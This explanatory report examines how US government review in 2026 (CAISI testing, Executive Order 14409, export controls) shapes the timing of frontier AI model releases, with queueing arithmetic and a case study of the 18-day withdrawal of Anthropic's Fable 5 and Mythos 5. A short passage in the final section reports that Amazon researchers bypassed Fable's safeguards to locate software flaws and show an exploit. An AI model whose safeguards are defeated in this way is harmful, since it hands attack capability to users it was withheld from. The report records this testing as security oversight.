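# How government oversight of private AI developers affects the speed of release decisions: bureaucracy, politics and conflicts of interest

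## What a release decision is and where government review can add time

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A few private companies build most of them. A release decision is the decision to give people outside the developer access to a model, whether selected partners or the public. Until 2026, American developers largely decided for themselves when to release a model. That year, the US government began to take part in these decisions by testing more models before launch, delaying one launch, and restricting two models that a company had already released. How much this slows releases depends on how long the government's review takes, what the developer would have been doing in the meantime, and what the officials stand to gain or lose.

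### From a trained model to public release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, engineers keep the model in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. During internal deployment, the company's staff use it under close monitoring for work that may include building the next model. External deployment is release, when the company adds protection against misuse by far more people.

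The system card (a developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks) that Anthropic issued for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 records these steps for one model. Because early signs in training pointed to unusually strong abilities, the company held its first 24-hour review of a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend, before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February. The company and outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model for risks such as hacking, weapons and loss of human control. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April, more than five weeks after staff began using it, Anthropic gave it to a small number of partners for defensive security work and kept it off general sale, although the company's safety policy did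 not require that restriction.

Trusted partners are organisations that the developer, the government or both choose to receive a model before the public does. General access is the last step, and it may come weeks later or not at all.

Within a company, a few people decide whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. A government review adds people beyond the company's decision-makers, usually late in the process, since release rules don't cover internal deployment. A developer waiting for permission to sell a model can therefore keep using it internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". Some governance has appeared since, mostly reporting requirements.

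### Five degrees of state involvement

Disclosure is the lightest degree of government review. California's law SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to send the state quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to report how they have used a model and how they expect it to be used. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither text specifies what a developer must reveal about internal use. Reports take staff time, but developers don't have to wait for a response before releasing a model, because the government isn't required to give one.

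Developers can go further by voluntarily giving the government access to their models for testing. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that the administration has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving CAISI models to evaluate before release, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May. The agreements also provide for work after release, according to NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. They give CAISI no veto. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) observes that nobody in government or at the companies is legally required to heed its findings.

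Under licensing, a developer may not release a product until a government body approves it, as with new drugs in the United States. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) likens Washington's testing to China's 2023 rules, which require providers of some generative AI services to carry out security assessments and file their algorithms with the state. The tests come at a similar stage in both countries, but the American agreements impose no legal duty. Firms may still wait for the government to agree before they release a product, which would be de facto licensing.

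Developers have more reason to wait if the government can also withdraw a model after its release. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls are legal restrictions on giving goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The power to withdraw a model works when the model runs on the developer's own computers. It is much less effective against an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because people keep the copies they have already downloaded.

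Finally, a government can control who gets access. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks participating developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain models before trusted partners receive them, and it lets officials help choose those partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that there are no public criteria for choosing them. Control over access doesn't necessarily delay anything, but it can determine which companies get to repair their software or improve their products some weeks before their rivals.

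### Added delay

A 30-day review does not necessarily make a release 30 days later. Let R be the number of days from submission to the government's answer, and T the number of days of work that the developer still had to do at the moment of submission. Then

added delay = max(0, R − T).

If the review takes 30 days (R) and the developer needs 20 days to get ready (T), the review adds 10 days. If T is 45, the review adds none, because the developer would not have been ready sooner. The review is on what project planners call the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the finishing date, only when R exceeds T.

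T can be long, and developers sometimes lengthen it themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training on the latest models meant for deployment, while engineers strengthened security and monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer. A two-week government review during such a pause would have added no time.

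That is only true if reviewers can work on an unfinished model. Further training changes a model's abilities, and officials may reasonably want to test the version the public will get. If they insist on the final version, T at submission falls close to zero and nearly all of R becomes added delay. So how early a developer is allowed to submit can matter as much as the official length of the review.

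Outsiders rarely know T. A company that is running late has an incentive to blame its reviewers, and officials have an incentive to blame the company, so public accounts of who delayed a launch deserve some suspicion. The formula also leaves out withdrawals, in which every day that a government keeps a released model from its users counts as delay.

### Why an answer may take a long time

The simplest reason government review can add time is a shortage of reviewers. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer puts the gap at almost six to one because it counts about $15 million for CAISI this year, including half of a two-year loan. It also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

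A simple queue shows why this matters more than one might expect. Let S be the average number of days that a review takes once it starts, and u the share of time that the reviewers are busy. The average time from submission to answer is

S / (1 − u).

If a review takes 10 days and reviewers are busy half the time, the average time to an answer is 20 days, 10 of them spent waiting for the review to start. If reviewers are busy 90% of the time, the average is 100 days, 90 of them spent waiting. Submissions only need to rise from about 18 to about 33 a year to cause this fivefold increase.

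These figures rest on strong assumptions:

- One team reviews one model at a time, in order of arrival.
- Submissions arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate.
- The length of a review varies at random in a particular way (an exponential distribution), with many short reviews and a few very long ones.
- Nobody gives up and leaves the queue, which has no maximum length.
- The system has run long enough to settle down, and u stays below 1. Otherwise the backlog grows without limit.

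Some of these assumptions make the result too pessimistic. If every review took exactly 10 days, the average wait at 90% utilization would be 45 days instead of 90. The queue at 90% would also hold nine models on average, counting the one under review, while only five companies had testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. A queue that long seems unlikely unless every update needs its own review. But rival developers tend to launch at about the same time, which lengthens queues. The 100 days are best read as an illustration of how much delay a little spare capacity can prevent.

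In the queue, unpredictable review times also add delay even when the average review takes no longer than the developer's remaining work. Suppose each developer has 20 days of work left at submission. If reviewers are busy half the time, the average answer also takes 20 days, but the average added delay is about 7 days, because late answers postpone releases and early ones don't bring them forward. If reviewers are busy 90% of the time, the average added delay is about 82 days.

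More staff will not help much where several agencies must agree. If three agencies each have a 90% chance of answering within 30 days, and their delays are independent, there is a 73% chance that all three will answer in time. If each agency waits for the previous one to answer, the total time is the sum of their times. Responsibility for CAISI itself also came to be shared. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the White House planned to bring three of CAISI's senior staff under two White House officials, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited six months earlier to co-manage the unit. A White House official gave coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason.

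Officials may also face more blame for a harmful approval than for a harmful wait. The victims of a bad approval can be identified, and legislators hold hearings about them, while people who would have benefited from an earlier release seldom know it. Suppose an official thinks a model has probability p of being harmful, and expects blame A for approving a harmful model and blame W for delaying a harmless one. An official who cared only about blame would approve the model when pA is less than (1 − p)W, or when p is below W/(A + W). If the two kinds of blame were equal, the official would approve any model less than 50% likely to do harm. If a bad approval brought nine times as much blame, the limit would drop to 10%, and the official would ask for more tests on models with a 10% to 50% chance of harm.

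Critics of drug regulation have long made this argument about drug reviewers. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler likewise attributed some delays to "bureaucratic thoughts of self-survival". He cited an estimate that the administrative costs of federal reviews, including delay, made gas sold across state lines 5 to 6% more expensive than gas sold within a state.

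Such caution serves the public if releasing a dangerous model really does nine times the harm of holding back a safe one, but it is excessive if the true ratio is lower. Under a president who promises American leadership in AI, an official might instead fear being blamed for holding a company back.

The last cause of delay is political bargaining. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department formally decided to restrict Mythos and Fable, but the decision really came out of a struggle among people with influence over the president, including the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff, a former AI adviser and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, with little effect on the decision. Faster testing would not shorten this kind of delay. The delay can also end abruptly, as when the Treasury Secretary and the chief of staff later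 pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access.

### Conflicts of interest and capture

The people doing this bargaining may have conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest is a private or institutional stake that could bias someone's official judgement, even if it never does. Owning shares in an AI company is one example. An institution's mission can also create a conflict. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, and Transformer notes that this could put it at odds with a testing unit whose priority is safety.

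The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it oversees. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work on models at OpenAI. Most people who understand frontier models learned about them at the companies that build them, so an agency that refused to hire from those companies would struggle to test the models. An official's past job at a firm can evidently count against the firm as well as for it. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, reportedly in part because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

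Regulatory capture occurs when regulation favours the interests of the regulated firms over the public's. The idea goes back largely to Stigler's 1971 paper, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase there. Stigler argued that an industry can try to use the state's power to coerce, which no company has, for its own benefit. He thought industries so often seek rules rather than money because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it, while a rule that keeps new firms out protects the profits of existing ones. Voters put up with this because no country can hold a separate vote on every such rule, so they leave the details to representatives.

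He predicted that every industry with enough political power would seek to control entry. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. In road haulage, the number of federally licensed carriers fell for decades while their freight grew immensely and more than 5,000 applications for new licences arrived each year.

Stigler concluded that "as a rule" industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit, which a reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later calls an overclaim. The economist Sam Peltzman's milder version seems easier to defend. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises it as the view that even rules that improve safety on balance can weaken competition, because large established firms bear costs such as those of drug approval far more easily than small innovators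 do. But Stigler's own data show that regulation can also favour small firms. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%, because small firms had votes and sympathy.

Capture can therefore speed up release decisions or slow them down. A regulator close to an established firm might approve its products quickly, and might also prolong the review of other firms' products. R would then be short for the favoured firm and long for its rivals, and the average across all firms might look ordinary. Detecting capture requires comparing the waiting times of similar products from different companies.

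### What a few cases can establish

The record of AI releases waiting on government review is short, and most of it comes from 2026 and a single administration. Older industries have longer records. Private developers of drugs, aircraft, nuclear reactors and encryption software have all had costly products whose launch dates could depend on an official's decision. The differences among these industries make them useful comparisons. Drug reviewers work to deadlines, aircraft regulators delegate inspections to the manufacturer, reactor reviews have run very long, and the US government has treated encryption software as a security matter.

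Such cases can show how a delay or a conflict arises, but not what share of all reviews end in a long delay or a biased decision, because cases become famous when something goes wrong. If 10 of 1,000 reviews end in scandal, and all 10 become famous along with one in every hundred of the uneventful reviews, then about half of the famous cases are scandals, although the true rate is 1%. Estimating the real rate would take a list of every review in a field, including the uneventful ones, and no long list of that kind can exist yet for frontier AI models.

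## The June 2026 executive order on government access to new models

Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, contains the main written procedure for showing a new American model to the government before release. Most of the order is about defending computer networks against AI-assisted attacks. Only its third section deals with access to new models, and that section makes participation voluntary for developers.

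### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day order

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April started weeks of argument inside the administration over how much control the government should take and which agency should hold it. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, replied on social media that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The Commerce Department wanted to keep running tests through CAISI, and the intelligence agencies wanted to take over the testing.

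The resulting draft would have let developers submit their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release, though SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the period as at least 90 days. Companies received the draft late on 19 May, and Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already in the air.

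Trump told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" and that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist with AI investments who had stepped down as White House AI adviser in March, had phoned Trump that morning. Kahn cites a Politico story that Sacks feared the voluntary review would become de facto licensing and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier that week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it.

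Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Their companies are developing models that compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had indicated support for the order. So companies on both sides had a commercial stake in the outcome.

The worry about speed was reasonable. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but accepted that a company taking part would launch later than one that stayed out. They also doubted that CAISI had the staff to handle all the models that might be waiting, and cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who said developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, an average of six models would be under review at once if each review took 90 days, and two if each took 30 days.

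The government would still have been involved in release decisions if the order had been cancelled. The White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, according to press reports that Kahn cites. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that without an order, officials would keep getting access through back channels, on terms they set case by case.

Trump signed a revised version twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. It shortened the window to 30 days. It may also have shifted responsibility. The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* says the draft told the National Cyber Director, a White House official, to design the framework for reviews. The signed order assigns that work to three departments, in consultation with the Director. The leaked draft already contained the clause against mandatory licensing, so that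 clause was not a concession to the objectors.

### Section 3, step by step

The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Three departments lead the work under section 3:

- the Treasury;
- the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence;
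- the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

Their first task was to develop a classified benchmark to test models' hacking ability. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes this "determination" after consulting several other officials. It is unclear from the wording whether that means only setting the threshold or also deciding whether each model exceeds it. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as both and objects that the same official would set the standard and apply it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

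The second task was to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and work with the government to choose those partners.

| Step | Who leads or decides | Whom they must consult | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the benchmark and framework | Treasury, War (through the NSA), Homeland Security (through CISA) | Chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), president's science adviser, Commerce (through NIST) | 60 days, to 1 August |
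| Set the threshold | NSA director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA director, others in the Department of War as appropriate | 60 days, to 1 August |
| Decide whether a model is covered | Unclear, probably the NSA director | Unclear | None |
| Examine a covered model | "The Federal Government" | Nobody named | Up to 30 days |
| Choose trusted partners | The developer and "the Federal Government" | Nobody named | None |

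Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what officials can do under section 3 but does not ban licensing altogether, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic's models.

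Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court. If officials took 45 days instead of 30, the developer could not sue them under the order. The developer could release the model anyway, though this might harm its relations with the government.

### What the 30 days mean for the public date

Under the order, the 30-day window ends when "other trusted partners" receive the model, and the public may have to wait longer. Many summaries, including Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, instead describe the window as 30 days before public release.

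The time between handing a model to the government and releasing it to the public is the government's period of access before the partners get the model plus the partners' period of access before the public does. Suppose a developer wants to launch on 1 October after three weeks with partners. The partners need the model by 10 September, so a government that uses its full 30 days needs it by 11 August, 51 days before the launch.

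If the developer had already planned three weeks with partners, only the government's 30-day review can add delay. If it has 20 days of work left and had planned to launch straight to the public, the review would add 10 days and the partner stage after it another 21, for a total delay of 31 days.

P can also be zero, because the order doesn't require the partner stage to last any particular length of time. The government doesn't have to use all 30 days either. The order therefore sets no minimum or maximum time between handover and public release.

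The cut from 90 days to 30 may also be smaller than it looks. Press accounts counted the draft's 90 days back from general release. If that is accurate, a 30-day review followed by a 60-day partner stage under the signed order would add up to the same 90 days.

Before the 30 days begin, somebody has to establish that the model is a covered frontier model, since the access clause applies to those, and the order sets no deadline for an answer. A developer that asks during training may lose no time, but one that asks only when the model is finished has to add the wait for this answer to G and P. The order also doesn't explain how officials would test a model's hacking ability before the access period begins.

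### Ten offices

Section 3 names six officials or departments, four of which act through another office, for a total of ten: the Treasury, the Department of War, the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security, CISA, the White House chief of staff, the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the Commerce Department and NIST. The leads must also coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate".

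The chance that all the agencies would answer within 30 days falls from 73% for three agencies, as in the earlier example, to 53% for six. That is probably too low, because the NSA director has to consult the others about the threshold but doesn't need their consent. The estimate also assumes that the agencies' delays are independent, which they wouldn't be in practice, since one call from the chief of staff could hurry several offices at once.

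Joint leadership is a more likely source of delay. The NSA director makes the final decision on the threshold, but nobody has that authority over the framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the Treasury first among the agencies responsible for the framework, although the order itself gives the three departments equal standing. They could easily disagree. For instance, the NSA might want to keep a model's abilities secret for longer, while CISA might want hospitals and utilities to start repairing their software. That disagreement would surface in the choice of partners, which the order doesn't assign to any particular office.

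Secrecy could also slow the consultation. Kahn points out that CAISI's experts don't necessarily have access to classified information. Commerce might have to comment on test results that its own testers couldn't read, or wait while they obtained clearance. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order also relies on existing budgets and doesn't specify what resources the benchmark would need.

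### The limits on CAISI

The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI was already testing models for the government. CAISI's only link to the order is through its parent body, NIST, which the three lead departments must consult. The order thus settled much of the dispute from May in favour of the security agencies.

A week after the signing, officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, identifies Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. CAISI was to continue its evaluations internally and keep working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

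Duplication adds delay if one group waits for the other, or if the developer's engineers answer the same questions twice. The pause in publication probably saved little time, since a report can appear after a release. But it removed one of the few ways for outsiders to learn what a government review had found and how long it had taken.

### The August framework

Developers had no framework to follow until August. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives noted the lack of one in late June, when the government asked them to stagger a launch.

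On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been completed by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests and the company's upcoming models, as Rozen reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026).

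The White House did not publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmark, and the threshold is also secret, but the framework is not classified. The official defended withholding it by saying that the government doesn't have to broadcast everything that is unclassified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that only companies in the process would see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found the framework still unpublished on 10 September, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found the same on 13 October.

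There is no official list of participants. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants. But much of the evidence is about who attended a briefing on 4 August, which doesn't show that they agreed to hand over models. The White House announced no agreements after that meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Musk's xAI, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is missing from these lists, though they may be incomplete.

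One rule did leak. Officials told the companies that they planned to review only closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. Open-weight models, which are the hardest to withdraw after release, would therefore face no wait. This exemption is odd if the aim is security, and officials have not explained it publicly. They may have thought the review would put American open-weight developers at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, or that they had little control over such releases.

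Government control over the companies' partners seems to have gone further than the order's language of collaboration suggests. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that the partner lists of Anthropic and OpenAI now need approval through a government programme called Gold Eagle. A White House official disputed this, saying in a statement quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can be legally free to choose its partners and still think it unwise to choose one that officials have rejected.

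### Secrecy and predictability

A secret benchmark is defensible because published test questions would help developers train their models to score well on them, or just below the threshold. Hostile governments might also learn from the questions which kinds of attack American officials fear most.

There is also a case for making the process voluntary. Agencies could set it up within 60 days without waiting for Congress and change it as models improved. A developer can withdraw from a review that takes too long, which gives officials a reason to be quick. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought early access was worth even the drawbacks of the 90-day draft, because it would give defenders time to find and repair weaknesses. But the Congressional Research Service warns that developers may decline to take part, and that the review may be too short to identify the risks.

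None of this explains why the procedure has to be secret. A developer could not improve its score by knowing which office answers its questions, when the 30 days begin, or what happens if they run out. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling".

Axios found that companies want to know early whether a model will be covered. For example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its next model is above the threshold, and asks only when the model is finished. Even if officials answer at once, a 30-day review means an expected delay of 12 days, though the actual delay would be either zero or 30 days. A developer that knew the threshold could test its own model, submit it a month before it was ready, and perhaps lose no time.

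Large developers can avoid much of this uncertainty because they can ask about a model during training, and the order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate". The uncertainty affects companies outside the process more, including customers planning around a launch and smaller developers that may not know whether they are near the threshold.

It is also harder to hold officials to unpublished rules. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which Conner also wrote, argues that the framework is voluntary only in name, because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. It warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor launch, or give one political party early access and not the other. The article offers no evidence that either has happened, but without published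 criteria or dates, outsiders would struggle to tell a biased delay from an ordinary one. Several senators have written to the administration asking for details.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres check the benchmark and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. It admits that outside assessors would take extra time, but considers the delay manageable because these centres already have secure facilities and Defense Department contracts. Publishing the partner criteria might well save time, since companies could avoid proposing partners whom officials would reject.

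### American tests before British ones

In August, Axios noted that nobody outside the process knew whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. The question came up in September over Britain's AI Security Institute, which usually tests leading models before their public release. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them.

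The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). An American official justified it by saying "they're American companies" and described it as the usual policy for new frontier models. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that officials also wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The companies reportedly did not object. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted the institute's access to another model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

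The request fits the order's text if the British institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners", since those partners come after the American government. It would delay a launch only if the developer waited for both tests. In September the developers released their new models before the British institute could test them, so the likely effect was a missed test rather than a later launch.

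On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times carried the story the next day in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The restriction had been publicly known for about three weeks at most. A developer scheduling a British test in that period would have had to change its plans twice, and press reports were the only public notice.

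### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

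None of the four leaders heads an office named in section 3, although Michael works in the Department of War. The task force could speed up decisions by giving agencies one place to settle disputes, with the chief of staff above them. It could also become another group whose view developers feel they need to know before a launch.

So far its work has focused more on incidents and risks than on approvals. Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks and other problems. Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on a voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September. Cairncross, whose office made the request about British testing, has been involved in both the accord and the limits on CAISI, although the order gives the National Cyber Director only a consulting role. A developer that wanted a quick answer would therefore benefit from consulting officials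 outside the lead departments listed in the order.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, as Stan reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Developers planning launches for spring 2027 therefore can't assume the August framework will still apply.

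## The 18-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models that had been on the market for three days. Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers that evening. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

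Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against use in hacking, and anyone could use it. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
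|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes export controls | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of organisations | No customers | Over 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | No customers | As on 26 June |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | The public | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

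### From a warning to a shutdown in about a day

The warning came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and whose researchers had been testing Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan report that on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the researchers' findings during a call with White House officials about something else, and the officials suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person who said Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

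On Friday morning Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others met to discuss the model. Around noon they asked to speak to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Amodei argued against this in three calls with senior officials. The letter imposing the controls arrived at 5:21 p.m., and customers lost access at about 10 p.m.

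### How a rule about foreign nationals reached everyone

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving any foreign person access to it, but it didn't order a shutdown. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The letter therefore covered foreign nationals living in America, including those who worked for Anthropic.

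Switching the models off for everyone was the only sure way for Anthropic to comply that evening. The rule took effect at once and carried criminal penalties, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed the many foreign nationals who live in the United States. Checking individual accounts would not have been enough either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that the rule could also reach companies' internal tools and automated agents, which may pass on requests from foreign employees.

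Officials may well have expected this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they used export controls to stop Americans from using Fable too. Officials had first asked Anthropic that Friday to withdraw the models altogether, which supports this reading.

### An uncertain legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce cited two powers in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that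 the models' hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for that fear, but finds no precedent for using the fear to justify a rule covering every foreign person in the world.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a user receives only the model's answers, not its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

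A foreign laboratory can train its own model on enough of those answers, a process called distillation, and Commerce could reply that this makes the answers a controlled release. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. It is hard to see why the rule should treat a model's answers more strictly. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on these and other grounds on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

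This kind of letter suited an emergency because few people had to approve it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Commerce doesn't need their agreement to tell a company that it needs a licence.

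### The security concern and Anthropic's reply

Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how a flaw could be exploited. The worry was that others could go further. *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026) points out that, since only the safeguards separate Fable from Mythos, a method of defeating all of them would give every Fable user the abilities Anthropic had reserved for Glasswing partners. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA.

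Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing unique to Mythos. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the flaws were minor and already known, and no tester had found a bypass that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. The company later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It added that no developer can yet make safeguards that nobody can bypass, so requiring them would stop almost all new releases.

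Anthropic had a stake in these results, but outside experts largely agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

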